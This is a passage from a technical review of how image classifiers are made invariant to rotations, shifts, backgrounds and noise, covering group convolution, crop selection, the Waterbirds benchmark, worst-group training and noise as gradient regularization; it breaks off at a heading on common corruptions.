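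A 2 by 2 image shows what averaging removes. Let the image be (a, b, c, d), with a and b in the top row, and let the score be w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + w₄d. Over the four quarter turns, pixel a visits every corner once, so its total weight is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄, and the same is true of b, c and d. The averaged score is therefore

F = w(a + b + c + d), with w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/4.

Averaging replaces the four weights with a single weight, so the three independent differences between the original weights no longer affect the score. If those weights sum to zero, the averaged score is zero for every image.

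This linear score discards more information than invariance requires. It gives the same value for two black pixels side by side as for two on a diagonal, although no quarter turn changes one pattern into the other. Adding a ReLU before averaging solves the problem. An example is f = max(a + d − b − c, 0), with 1 for black and 0 for white. For the diagonal pattern (1, 0, 0, 1), the four turns give 2, 0, 2 and 0, with an average of 1. For the side-by-side pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), all four turns give 0. The average is invariant and still separates the patterns, so it is better to average after the nonlinear layers than before them.

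Averaging takes one run of the network for each transformation. Quarter turns need four runs, but all the combinations of a circular shift and a quarter turn on an MNIST image would need 3,136. Averaging over a random sample of transformations takes fewer runs but is only approximately invariant. Averaging over a limited range, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, is also only approximately invariant. If an image arrives tilted by 10 degrees, its average covers −20 to 40 degrees relative to the upright image, while the upright image's average covers −30 to 30 degrees, so the two share only five sixths of their range.

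Changes of scale do not fit the finite recipe. Repeatedly enlarging an image by the same factor never returns it to its original size, so no finite set of enlargements and reductions forms a group, except the set containing only "no change". The network's designer has to choose a smallest and a largest size, and invariance breaks down near those limits.

### Rotating the filters with group convolution

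Cohen and Welling's group convolution gives the same exact guarantee for quarter turns without running the whole network four times. It transforms the filters instead and records which orientation produced each response.

Take a filter with weights (1, 1, −1, −1), in the same order as the pixels, which measures how much more ink the top row has than the bottom row. The first layer makes four copies of it by quarter turns. The copies respond to ink at the top, on the right, at the bottom and on the left. On a patch with ink along the top, (1, 1, 0, 0), their responses are

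(2, 0, −2, 0).

Turn the patch clockwise, so that the ink is on the right, and the responses become

(0, 2, 0, −2).

The numbers stay the same but move one place along the list. On a full image, each rotated copy of the filter slides over every position and produces a map of responses. Turning the image turns each map and moves it to the next orientation in the list. A ReLU preserves this pattern because it acts on each number separately.

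The next layer receives four maps, one for each orientation, and its filters have separate weights for each. To turn such a filter by 90 degrees, the layer rotates the weights in space and moves them one place along the list of orientations. If we ignore position, a filter with orientation weights (1, 1, 0, 0) responds to a corner, because it combines an edge at the top with an edge on the right. Its three rotated copies have weights (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). If each edge contributes 1, the largest of the four responses is 2 for a corner and 1 for a bar with edges on opposite sides, whichever way the shape is turned. The network therefore keeps the angle between the edges even though it will discard their absolute direction.

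After the last such layer, the network takes the maximum or the mean over orientations and positions, which makes the result invariant. This holds for any weights, including random ones before training, as long as steps such as downsampling treat the four directions alike.

For the same number of free weights, a group convolution computes four times as many maps as an ordinary one, so engineers long regarded these networks as slow. Two recent designs turn the symmetry into a saving. Suppose a mirror reflection swaps two numbers p and q inside the network. An equivariant linear layer must then have the form

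p′ = αp + βq and q′ = βp + αq

which takes four multiplications. In terms of sums and differences, the same layer is

p′ + q′ = (α + β)(p + q) and p′ − q′ = (α − β)(p − q)

which takes two. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) uses this change of variables to build mirror-equivariant versions of modern image networks with about half the weights and half the arithmetic.

Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, extend the method to the eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections. They apply it to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process a vector of numbers for each patch. A linear map on eight numbers normally takes 64 multiplications, and their version takes 12. In a very large transformer trained on ImageNet, this cut the total arithmetic by about 40 percent without lowering accuracy. The saving in time is smaller, because current graphics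 processors can't fully exploit the simpler layers unless the network is wide. One variant keeps the saving but loses the guarantee, because it drops equivariance in its later layers. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts in any variant, since the network adds a different signal to each patch according to its position.

Invariance to quarter turns also does little to make a network robust to a tilt of 20 degrees. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, a group-convolution network for shifts, quarter turns and reflections, on the CIFAR-10 grid. With standard training, its worst-case accuracy was 16.9 percent, only 7 points above the ordinary network's. Adding random rotations to training raised it to 71.6 percent, slightly below the ordinary network trained with one random copy and a penalty. G-ResNet44 was more accurate on unmodified images, at 93.1 percent against 89.5, though it also has more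 layers. Yang and colleagues did not train G-ResNet44 with the penalty.

### Downsampling without losing shifts

Convolution is equivariant to shifts until a layer keeps only every second response, a step known as striding. Take a row of eight pixels with one black pixel in the third position, counting from one:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Suppose a row of pixels has one black pixel, at position 3, written as 1, and the rest are 0. Keeping only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. If the black pixel moves one place to the right, the same step gives 0, 0, 0, 0, and later layers can't recover the pixel.

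Anti-aliasing blurs the row before discarding anything. One such blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The original row becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0, and keeping every second value gives 0, 0.5, 0, 0. The shifted row gives 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0. The two results still differ, but both sum to 0.5. With this blur, the kept values sum to half the row's total, whatever the row contains and however far it shifts (with wrap-around at the ends). A final layer that averages over positions therefore gives the same result despite the shift, but one that takes the maximum does not.

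According to sampling theory, a grid can represent only patterns that repeat at most once every two steps. Downsampling turns finer patterns into false coarse ones, called aliases, which change when the image moves by a pixel. Blurring before downsampling removes most of the fine patterns, but also some detail. It does not make a deep network exactly invariant, because a ReLU puts a sharp bend in the signal wherever it cuts off negative values, and sharp bends contain fine patterns that the next downsampling step can alias.

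Two kinds of design remove this remaining error. *Alias-Free Convnets* replaces the ReLU with polynomials, which create only a limited amount of fine detail. Other designs use the image's content to choose whether a layer keeps the odd or the even positions, so the choice moves with the image. Both give complete invariance to circular shifts by whole pixels. According to figures that Shifman and Weiss collected from the original papers, two small networks of the second kind reach 67.6 and 69.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and the alias-free network reaches 82.1 percent. The guarantee does not hold when a shift brings new scenery into the frame, as the earlier tests with camera shifts showed.

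### Choosing a standard crop before the network runs

A builder can also leave the network alone and bring each image into a standard position first. Shifman and Weiss do this for shifts with a method they call robust inference by crop selection:

1. Take every crop of k by k pixels from an image of n by n pixels.
2. Compute a score for each crop from its pixels alone, by a fixed rule.
3. Discard every crop at the edge of the range of positions, and every crop whose score is not higher than the scores of its eight neighbours.
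4. Run the network on the highest-scoring crop that remains.

If two shifted versions of a picture lead to the same crop, the network receives identical pixels and so produces the same label and representation for both. The crop does not have to be centred on the object for this to hold.

The guarantee follows from counting crops. Along each axis there are n − k + 1 positions for a crop. If the camera may move by up to Δ pixels in either direction, the shifted versions of the image together contain n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions, and all versions share n − k + 1 − 2Δ of them. Suppose the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere. If it falls on a shared crop, every version selects that crop, so the probability that some shift changes the output is at most

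1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the fraction is 83/87 and its square is 0.91, so the output stays the same under every one-pixel shift for at least 91 percent of images. For shifts of up to nine pixels, this lower bound falls to 42 percent. Both bounds are averages over images and depend on the assumption about scores, so they do not guarantee that the output stays the same for any particular photograph.

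A larger crop keeps more of the picture but weakens the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy with 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, but these crops have only 33 possible positions along each axis, so the formula guarantees just 78 percent for one-pixel shifts.

They tried two scoring rules. One multiplies the crop by a fixed random pattern and keeps the remainder after a division, which makes the score behave almost like a random number. The other uses a "Mexican hat" pattern, with a positive centre and a negative ring, which favours crops with a large blob in the middle. The two rules gave similar results, which supports the claim that the choice of crop only has to be repeatable. The table gives the second rule's results, in percent, on the same 1,000 photographs as in the earlier shift tests.

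| Network | Accuracy | Same label, every one-pixel shift | Same neighbour, every one-pixel shift | Same neighbour, every shift up to nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 93.5 | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 98.8 | 95.1 | 63.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 94.4 | 65.6 | 29.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L with crop selection | 78.9 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 61.0 |

The results exceed the guaranteed minimum because two different crops often lead to the same answer. Accuracy falls by less than 2 points with DINOv2 but by more than 4 with ConvNeXt-L, so builders should measure the loss on their own network before adopting the method.

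For circular shifts, crops can wrap around the edges of the image. Every shifted version of an image then has the same n² crops, and the method always selects the same one unless scores tie. This makes DINOv2 completely invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts without further training, and its accuracy of 83.9 percent is almost the same as without the method. Crop selection does not handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel, rotations or changes of scale.

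### Searching for a familiar pose

*Tilt your Head* (Schmidt and Stober, 2024) brings rotated, resized and slanted images into a standard pose by trying many poses on a trained classifier. It first rotates the image to 17 angles and scores each result. It keeps the few best candidates, with at most one per predicted label, then tries 17 sizes for each, and then 17 amounts of slant.

The score has to measure how familiar a pose is to a network that was never trained on poses. Raw confidence is unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it rises again when a picture is turned by 90 degrees, and also rises when the picture is shrunk almost to nothing. Schmidt and Stober therefore average the confidence over several runs with random parts of the network switched off, smooth it over neighbouring poses, and look for the sharpest peak rather than the highest value.

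Small networks trained on upright images were tested on images with any rotation, a size change of up to a quarter, and some slant. The search raised accuracy from 50 to 89 percent on MNIST without the nines, from 32 to 66 percent on German traffic signs, and from 26 to only 38 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST result varied by about 14 points between runs with different random changes. Group convolution was tested only on rotated MNIST, where it did better than the search at most angles.

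The evidence is weaker for scale alone. On a test set of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the search improved accuracy for rotated objects, left it unchanged for resized ones and slightly lowered it for moved ones. Schmidt and Stober suggest that ImageNet photographs already show objects at many sizes, so the network has learned to handle them from the data.

The method isn't guaranteed to find the right answer, and it can give a wrong one with high confidence, for example by turning a 5 until it resembles a 9. It is also slow. With two candidates kept at each of three levels, the network must process 17 + 34 + 34 = 85 versions of each image, and process each version repeatedly for the averaging. Schmidt and Stober recommend the method where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in medical X-rays or satellite images.

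### Whether training data can teach a symmetry

Augmentation, group convolution and pose selection reflect different answers to the long-debated question of whether a network should have a symmetry built in or learn it from examples. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes the debate as ongoing.

The main objection to learned symmetry is that it may hold only near the training data. Suppose all the training images are evenly grey 2 by 2 squares. Rotating them changes nothing, so augmentation has no effect. Training adjusts only the sum of the four weights and leaves the differences between them at their random starting values. A new image with one black corner then gets a score that depends on which corner is black, even though the network is invariant on its training set.

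Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks reduces the remaining error. Each network starts with different random weights, so the resulting differences in their predictions tend to cancel, and with K networks the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, even on inputs far from the training data, provided that training includes every transformation in the group. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks don't need to be infinitely wide, and their proof also covers ordinary training with random augmentation.

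This result applies to the average, so a single trained network has no such guarantee, and using an ensemble means running every member. Dong and colleagues study a related case, Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions. They derive conditions for exact equivariance and bounds on the error when those conditions fail. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports small synthetic tests of single networks. In these tests, augmentation over a whole group could match a network with built-in equivariance on the task, but it never produced exact equivariance.

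Networks do worse when training includes only part of the group. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles, then left the upright images of one class out of training. If the class was 5, for example, the training data included 5s at seven angles and every other digit at all eight. A network that had learned the general rule that rotation doesn't change a digit's label would recognize the upright 5s. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer all did much worse on them than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

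Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks, whose predictions amount to a vote of the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input. An upright 5 may be more similar to other upright digits than to a 5 turned by 45 degrees, and the fact that other digits keep their labels when turned doesn't affect the prediction. The theory predicts success only when the classes are far enough apart and the angles close enough together. In the experiments, accuracy on the missing pose rose as the number of angles grew. The practical lesson is to augment every class over the whole required range, because the network learns little about one class from rotated examples of the others.

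### Evidence from larger models

Enough data and computation might still make built-in symmetry unnecessary. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design on simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. Each network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. Moving, turning or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way, so the symmetry is exact.

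With few training scenes, the equivariant network did far better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the same scenes thousands of times. With practically unlimited scenes, augmentation made no difference, yet the equivariant network still had about half the error at every computing budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the lowest achievable error at a budget C as

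1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

These formulas put the advantage at a factor of about 2.3 for the smallest compute budget and 1.8 for the largest. The narrowing is within the uncertainty of the exponents, so the data do not show whether the advantage would survive at far larger budgets. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently.

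Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in symmetry grows with the amount of computation used in training. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, and they trained on up to 34 million examples. Ten times as much computation cut the error by about 28 percent for an ordinary network and by about 60 percent for the network with the most detailed built-in treatment of rotation. The pattern held when they measured training time on the same hardware instead. Penalizing the ordinary network for violations of symmetry, using five random rotations per molecule, took about six times as much computation and did not make the error fall faster as computation increased. Averaging its predictions over several rotations lowered the error but did not improve that rate either, and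 the benefit soon levelled off.

The four designs in that study also differ in ways other than symmetry, such as how many atoms can jointly influence one step of the calculation, so symmetry may not account for the whole difference. Within a single design, describing directions in finer detail also improved the rate, which again suggests that equivariance helps. However, Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of some prominent models for protein structure and the shapes of small molecules saw no benefit from equivariance, so they dropped it and relied on augmentation.

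The results of Nordström and colleagues suggest that, for photographs, building in symmetry under quarter turns and reflections mainly saves computation, since accuracy stayed about the same. Photographs have a weaker symmetry than molecules. A molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, but cars and trees are nearly always upright, and a network can use that fact.

### Which method suits which task

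Built-in equivariance makes most sense when the symmetry is exact and every orientation is equally likely, as with molecules and many microscope images. The results on force fields suggest that such designs remain worthwhile with large datasets. For digits and street scenes, where only small tilts should preserve the label, penalized augmentation fits better because the builder can set the range of angles directly. The builder still has to test the trained network on a grid of angles, since training doesn't guarantee invariance at angles between those it sampled.

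If the network is too expensive to retrain, averaging is the simplest remedy for a small group such as quarter turns. Crop selection is better for shifts, particularly when other software uses the network's representation. It is the only method here with a guarantee for camera movement, and it needs just one run of the network. Pose search is a last resort for slow, careful work on images with unknown rotation. Changes of scale have no equally exact solution, so training images should show objects at every size expected in use.

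Built-in invariance and data augmentation can also work together. Adding random rotations to G-ResNet44's training raised its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 55 points, because the built-in layers handle quarter turns exactly and the augmentation trains the network on the angles in between.

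## Making predictions independent of the background

A classifier should give a cow the same label on a beach as in a pasture. None of the exact methods for shifts and rotations can guarantee this. A program can rotate any image by moving its pixels according to one fixed rule, but to change the background, it must first identify the object's pixels, which differ from image to image.

### Object, mask and background

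Let m be a mask, a grid with 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. An image of object o against background b is then

x = m ⊙ o + (1 − m) ⊙ b

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, split images in this way. Invariance to the background means that

f(m ⊙ o + (1 − m) ⊙ b) = f(m ⊙ o + (1 − m) ⊙ b′)

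for any two backgrounds b and b′ in a stated set. The set should leave out backgrounds that contain another labelled object, since a cat in front of a dog has two defensible labels.

Even a small image has far too many possible backgrounds to average over. If a digit covers 184 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the other 600 can take 256^600 combinations of values, or about 10^1445. Weight sharing, the basis of group convolution, also fails, because it applies the same transformations to every image. If one image has its object in the left half and another in the right half, the network should ignore the right half of the first image and the left half of the second. A layer that imposed both rules on all images would ignore every pixel. The network therefore has to determine what to ignore for each image separately, and it can get this wrong.

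### How a network comes to rely on the background

The standard small example is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes. The network has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

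| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is correct on 4,555 of these images, or 95 percent. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rule is correct on half the images. It is wrong on every image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

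Only 240 training images contradict the rule, and a large network can memorize them. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet50 network learned to label every training image correctly, but its *worst-group accuracy* on the test set, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 60.0 percent. Its average accuracy was still 97.3 percent, because that average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 percent.

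Such a network has still learned a lot about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, and worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. For a network trained without mismatched images, it rose from 38.4 to 94 percent. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped because it contains dozens of kinds of bird.

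Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for each class is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For example, if the bird adds 1 towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 1.5, the total is −0.5. The network then predicts "landbird" even though it recognized the bird, because it gives the forest too much weight.

### Early tests with new places and swapped backgrounds

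Each wildlife camera stays in one place, so the background in its photographs hardly changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on 15 classes of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06 percent of images taken at those locations on other days, and 41.04 percent of images from nine new locations in the same region. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 percent, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones. Lighting and camera type also varied between locations, so the background may not explain the whole increase.

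In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled the background directly. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Each background came from the object's own class in one test set, and from a class picked at random in another. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes.

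Both test sets contain the same rough cut-out edges, so the edges do not affect the comparison. Without this control, the effect of the background would look much larger. ResNet50 scored 96.2 percent on the original photographs, 82.3 percent on same-class backgrounds and 76.3 percent on random ones. Accuracy therefore drops by about 20 points on random backgrounds, but it drops by about 14 even when the new background suits the object.

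Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found one that made a network predict the background's class.

### Measurements on current models

More recent models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes. They used the weights of trained classifiers to measure how related two classes are. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. It fell for all 35 models tested, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. These drops are averages. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy rose as the background became less related.

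Bersch and colleagues traced some of one vision transformer's errors to how it combines information from image patches. Many patches pointed to the right object, but the model's final answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the images they had used to develop the method.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, searched for the pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background that gave classifiers the lowest accuracy. Li used 20 classifiers to find this pairing and tested 20 others on new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7 percent on the hardest pairing and 50.3 percent on random pairings. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the drop. These averages cover only 14 of the 20 test classifiers, because Li excluded six whose number of correct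 answers changed by more than 8 in 800 when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds.

The background can also mislead vision-language models. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds with an instruction to ignore the background. It was right on 86.5 percent of images overall but only 70.6 percent in its worst group. CLIP scored 60.0 and 31.5 percent, respectively. Neither model had trained on the dataset, which defines waterbirds by a list of species, so some errors may reflect a different definition of waterbird. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that such models may rely on the background even when the object is missing from the picture.

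### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

The most direct remedy is a form of data augmentation that breaks the link between object and background. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, automate it as follows:

1. A segmentation model receives the image and its label, and proposes masks for the object.
2. An inpainting model fills the hole that each mask leaves in the background.
3. Six trained classifiers score the results. The program keeps the mask whose cut-out object is easy to recognize and whose filled background shows little trace of it.
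4. During training, the program pastes the object onto a random background, at a random position and size, and blurs the edges slightly.

This raised accuracy by up to 6 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by up to 19 points on test sets of unusual images. When training already included strong augmentation, the ImageNet gain was only about 0 to 3 points. The method needs no hand-drawn masks, but general segmentation models may do badly on industrial or scientific images. For such images, Roder and Schweighofer train a small detector on a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds) in which a person has marked the patches that contain the object.

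Cut-out edges do not reveal the label if every training image has them, but they make the training images unlike real photographs. Mixing in unaltered images reduces this problem. Xiao and colleagues avoided using learned inpainting to fill the hole left by a removed object because a model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would put the class back into the background. Backgrounds generated from text prompts can also contain unwanted objects, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes.

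### Masking the background in use

A builder can instead replace everything outside the object with grey before the classifier runs. With a perfect mask, the prediction is exactly invariant to the background, because b no longer enters the calculation. But another network has to compute the mask from the whole image, and an unfamiliar background can cause errors in that network too. Wildlife researchers use a looser version of this method. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), a general detector first finds the animal, and a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled images then identifies it.

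Masking works best when the classifier has also trained on masked images. The models that Bersch and colleagues tested lost about 12 to 16 points when objects appeared on neutral backgrounds. The reverse mismatch also lowers accuracy. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on birds against grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5 percent on test images with grey backgrounds but 75.2 percent on images with scenery.

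### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so 56 waterbirds on land count for very little. Sagawa and colleagues minimize the largest of the group averages instead:

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm starts by giving every group the same priority. At each update, it draws an image, multiplies the priority of that image's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the priorities so that they sum to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that image, making the adjustment proportional to the group's priority. Suppose η is 1, one of four groups has a loss of 2, and the others have a loss of 0.1. After one update for each group, the difficult group's priority rises from 25 to 69 percent.

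Minimizing the loss of the worst group does little for a network that can memorize its training data, because the loss then approaches zero in every group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 76.9 percent with the usual settings. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorization and raised this accuracy to 84.6 percent. With the same penalty, ordinary training reached only 21.3 percent, because it fit the large groups by fitting the small ones poorly.

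For small groups, the model also tends to be less accurate on new images than on training images. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 percent.

The method needs a background label for every training image. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tested it with some of these labels missing and found no improvement over ordinary training for the minority groups. The method also protects only groups defined in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most of the existing methods it tested lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of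 species within the minority group changed.

### Retraining the last layer

If the network already recognizes the bird but gives the background too much weight, changing the weights in its last layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the network normally. They then keep the other layers fixed and replace the last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. In this set the background does not help predict the label, so its weight falls. In the earlier example, changing the forest's contribution from −1.5 to −0.2 raises the total from −0.5 to 0.8, so the network predicts "waterbird".

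Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Only the small balanced set needs background labels, and fitting one layer takes minutes even for a large dataset. But this set must contain mismatched images, which may be rare or hard to photograph. Roder and Schweighofer compared the methods on Waterbirds with and without such images in the training data. The table gives their worst-group accuracy in percent.

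| Method | Extra information | With mismatched images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Worst-group training | Background label for every image | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Pasting onto other backgrounds | Object patches marked in 287 images | Over 92.7 | 92.2 |

Without mismatched images, only pasting works, because it creates the missing combinations. The score for worst-group training is lower than the one Sagawa and colleagues achieved, partly because Roder and Schweighofer did not use group labels to decide when to stop training.

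Last-layer retraining also fails if the earlier layers have not learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading correlations.

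### When the background is evidence

Backgrounds often carry useful information, and discarding it can lower accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the object's class about 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They also point out that people rely on context when an object is blurred or distorted.

Whether a classifier should use the background depends on where it will be used. Suppose a blurred bird over water looks three times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird, judging by the bird alone. If birds match their backgrounds 95 percent of the time, water is 19 times as likely to appear behind a waterbird as behind a landbird. The odds become 19 to 3 in favour of a waterbird, a probability of 86 percent. If both kinds of bird appear equally often over water, the background provides no evidence about the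 type of bird, and the probability of a landbird stays at 75 percent. The best prediction for the same image therefore differs between the two places, and we cannot tell from the training images in which one the classifier will be used.

The case for invariance to the background is strongest when the correlation between object and background may change, as when someone installs a camera at a new site. Where the correlation holds, invariance lowers accuracy. In the Waterbirds experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. For some labels, such as "coral reef", the setting is part of the meaning, so ignoring it would be excessive invariance.

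A developer can also require invariance only for images in which a person could name the object with the background removed. The classifier may then use the background when the object is unclear, but a beach should not change its answer about a clearly visible cow. This compromise looks feasible because, in tests by Xiao and colleagues, the more accurate networks were both better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them.

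## Making predictions withstand noise

Unlike a change of background, noise alters the object's own pixels. A grainy photograph of a cow should still be labeled "cow" as long as a person can make out the animal.

*Random noise* changes each pixel by an independent random amount. The usual model is Gaussian noise, where each amount is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A *common corruption*, such as blur, fog or JPEG compression, imitates a physical or digital process and often changes neighbouring pixels together. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change that an attacker picks to cause an error in a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to corruptions as average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in use, and contrasts it with worst-case accuracy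 under adversarial perturbations.

### Why noise is not a symmetry

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the set of all patterns that could be added to an image is a group, since subtracting a pattern undoes it. But invariance under this group would be useless, because adding the right pattern turns any image into any other. The orbit of every image is therefore the whole input space, and an invariant classifier must give every image the same answer. The small patterns alone do not form a group, just as small rotations alone do not.

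Real noise can't be undone either, because nobody knows which pattern the camera added, and a pixel that noise pushes past white is recorded as white, however far past it went. Blur and compression also permanently discard fine detail.

Repeatedly adding noise to an image eventually makes its label incorrect. The variances of independent noise add up, so k independent additions of noise with standard deviation σ give a total standard deviation of σ√k. If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a hundred additions at 0.05 give a total standard deviation of 0.5, or half the range. With enough further noise, the image is almost pure static and no label is correct. Noise added only once can also be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of a standard corruption test because the damage often hides the object. A specification for noise therefore has to set a maximum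 level, measured from a clean image.

### Noise training as a penalty on the gradient

The simplest remedy is to add fresh noise to each training image every time it comes up, and keep its label. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does when the noise is small. Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the squared error (y(x) − t)² as its loss. The gradient ∇y(x) lists how fast the output changes with each pixel. For a small noise vector ξ,

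y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·∇y(x) + a curvature term in the squares and products of the noise values.

Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Single noise values average to zero, because positive and negative ones are equally likely. Products of noise at two different pixels also average to zero, because the values are independent. The square of each noise value averages to σ². What remains is

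average loss ≈ (y(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇y(x)‖² + a term proportional to σ²(y(x) − t) times the curvature.

Bishop shows that the last term can be dropped. At the minimum of the total loss, the output differs from the average target by an amount of order σ², so the term, averaged over the targets, is of order σ⁴. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a shorter argument for networks that fit their training data, where y(x) − t is close to zero.

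To first order in σ², training with noise is ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. This squared length is a sum over all pixels and treats all directions equally, so the penalty also applies in off-manifold directions, where the data alone do not constrain the weights. For a linear output w·x, the formula is exact and the gradient is w. With 784 weights of size 0.05, ‖w‖² is 1.96, and noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.0196 to the loss. Halving every weight cuts the penalty to a quarter and halves the effect of the most damaging perturbation of a given size.

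The penalty is weaker for classifiers that train on probabilities. For their loss, Bishop's penalty is the squared gradient of the probability y divided by y(1 − y). If the network computes y from a score with the usual S-shaped function, this equals the score's squared gradient multiplied by y(1 − y). That factor is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives the right class 99 percent. Small noise therefore does little to flatten the score around images that the network already classifies with confidence.

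### Common corruptions and ImageNet-C

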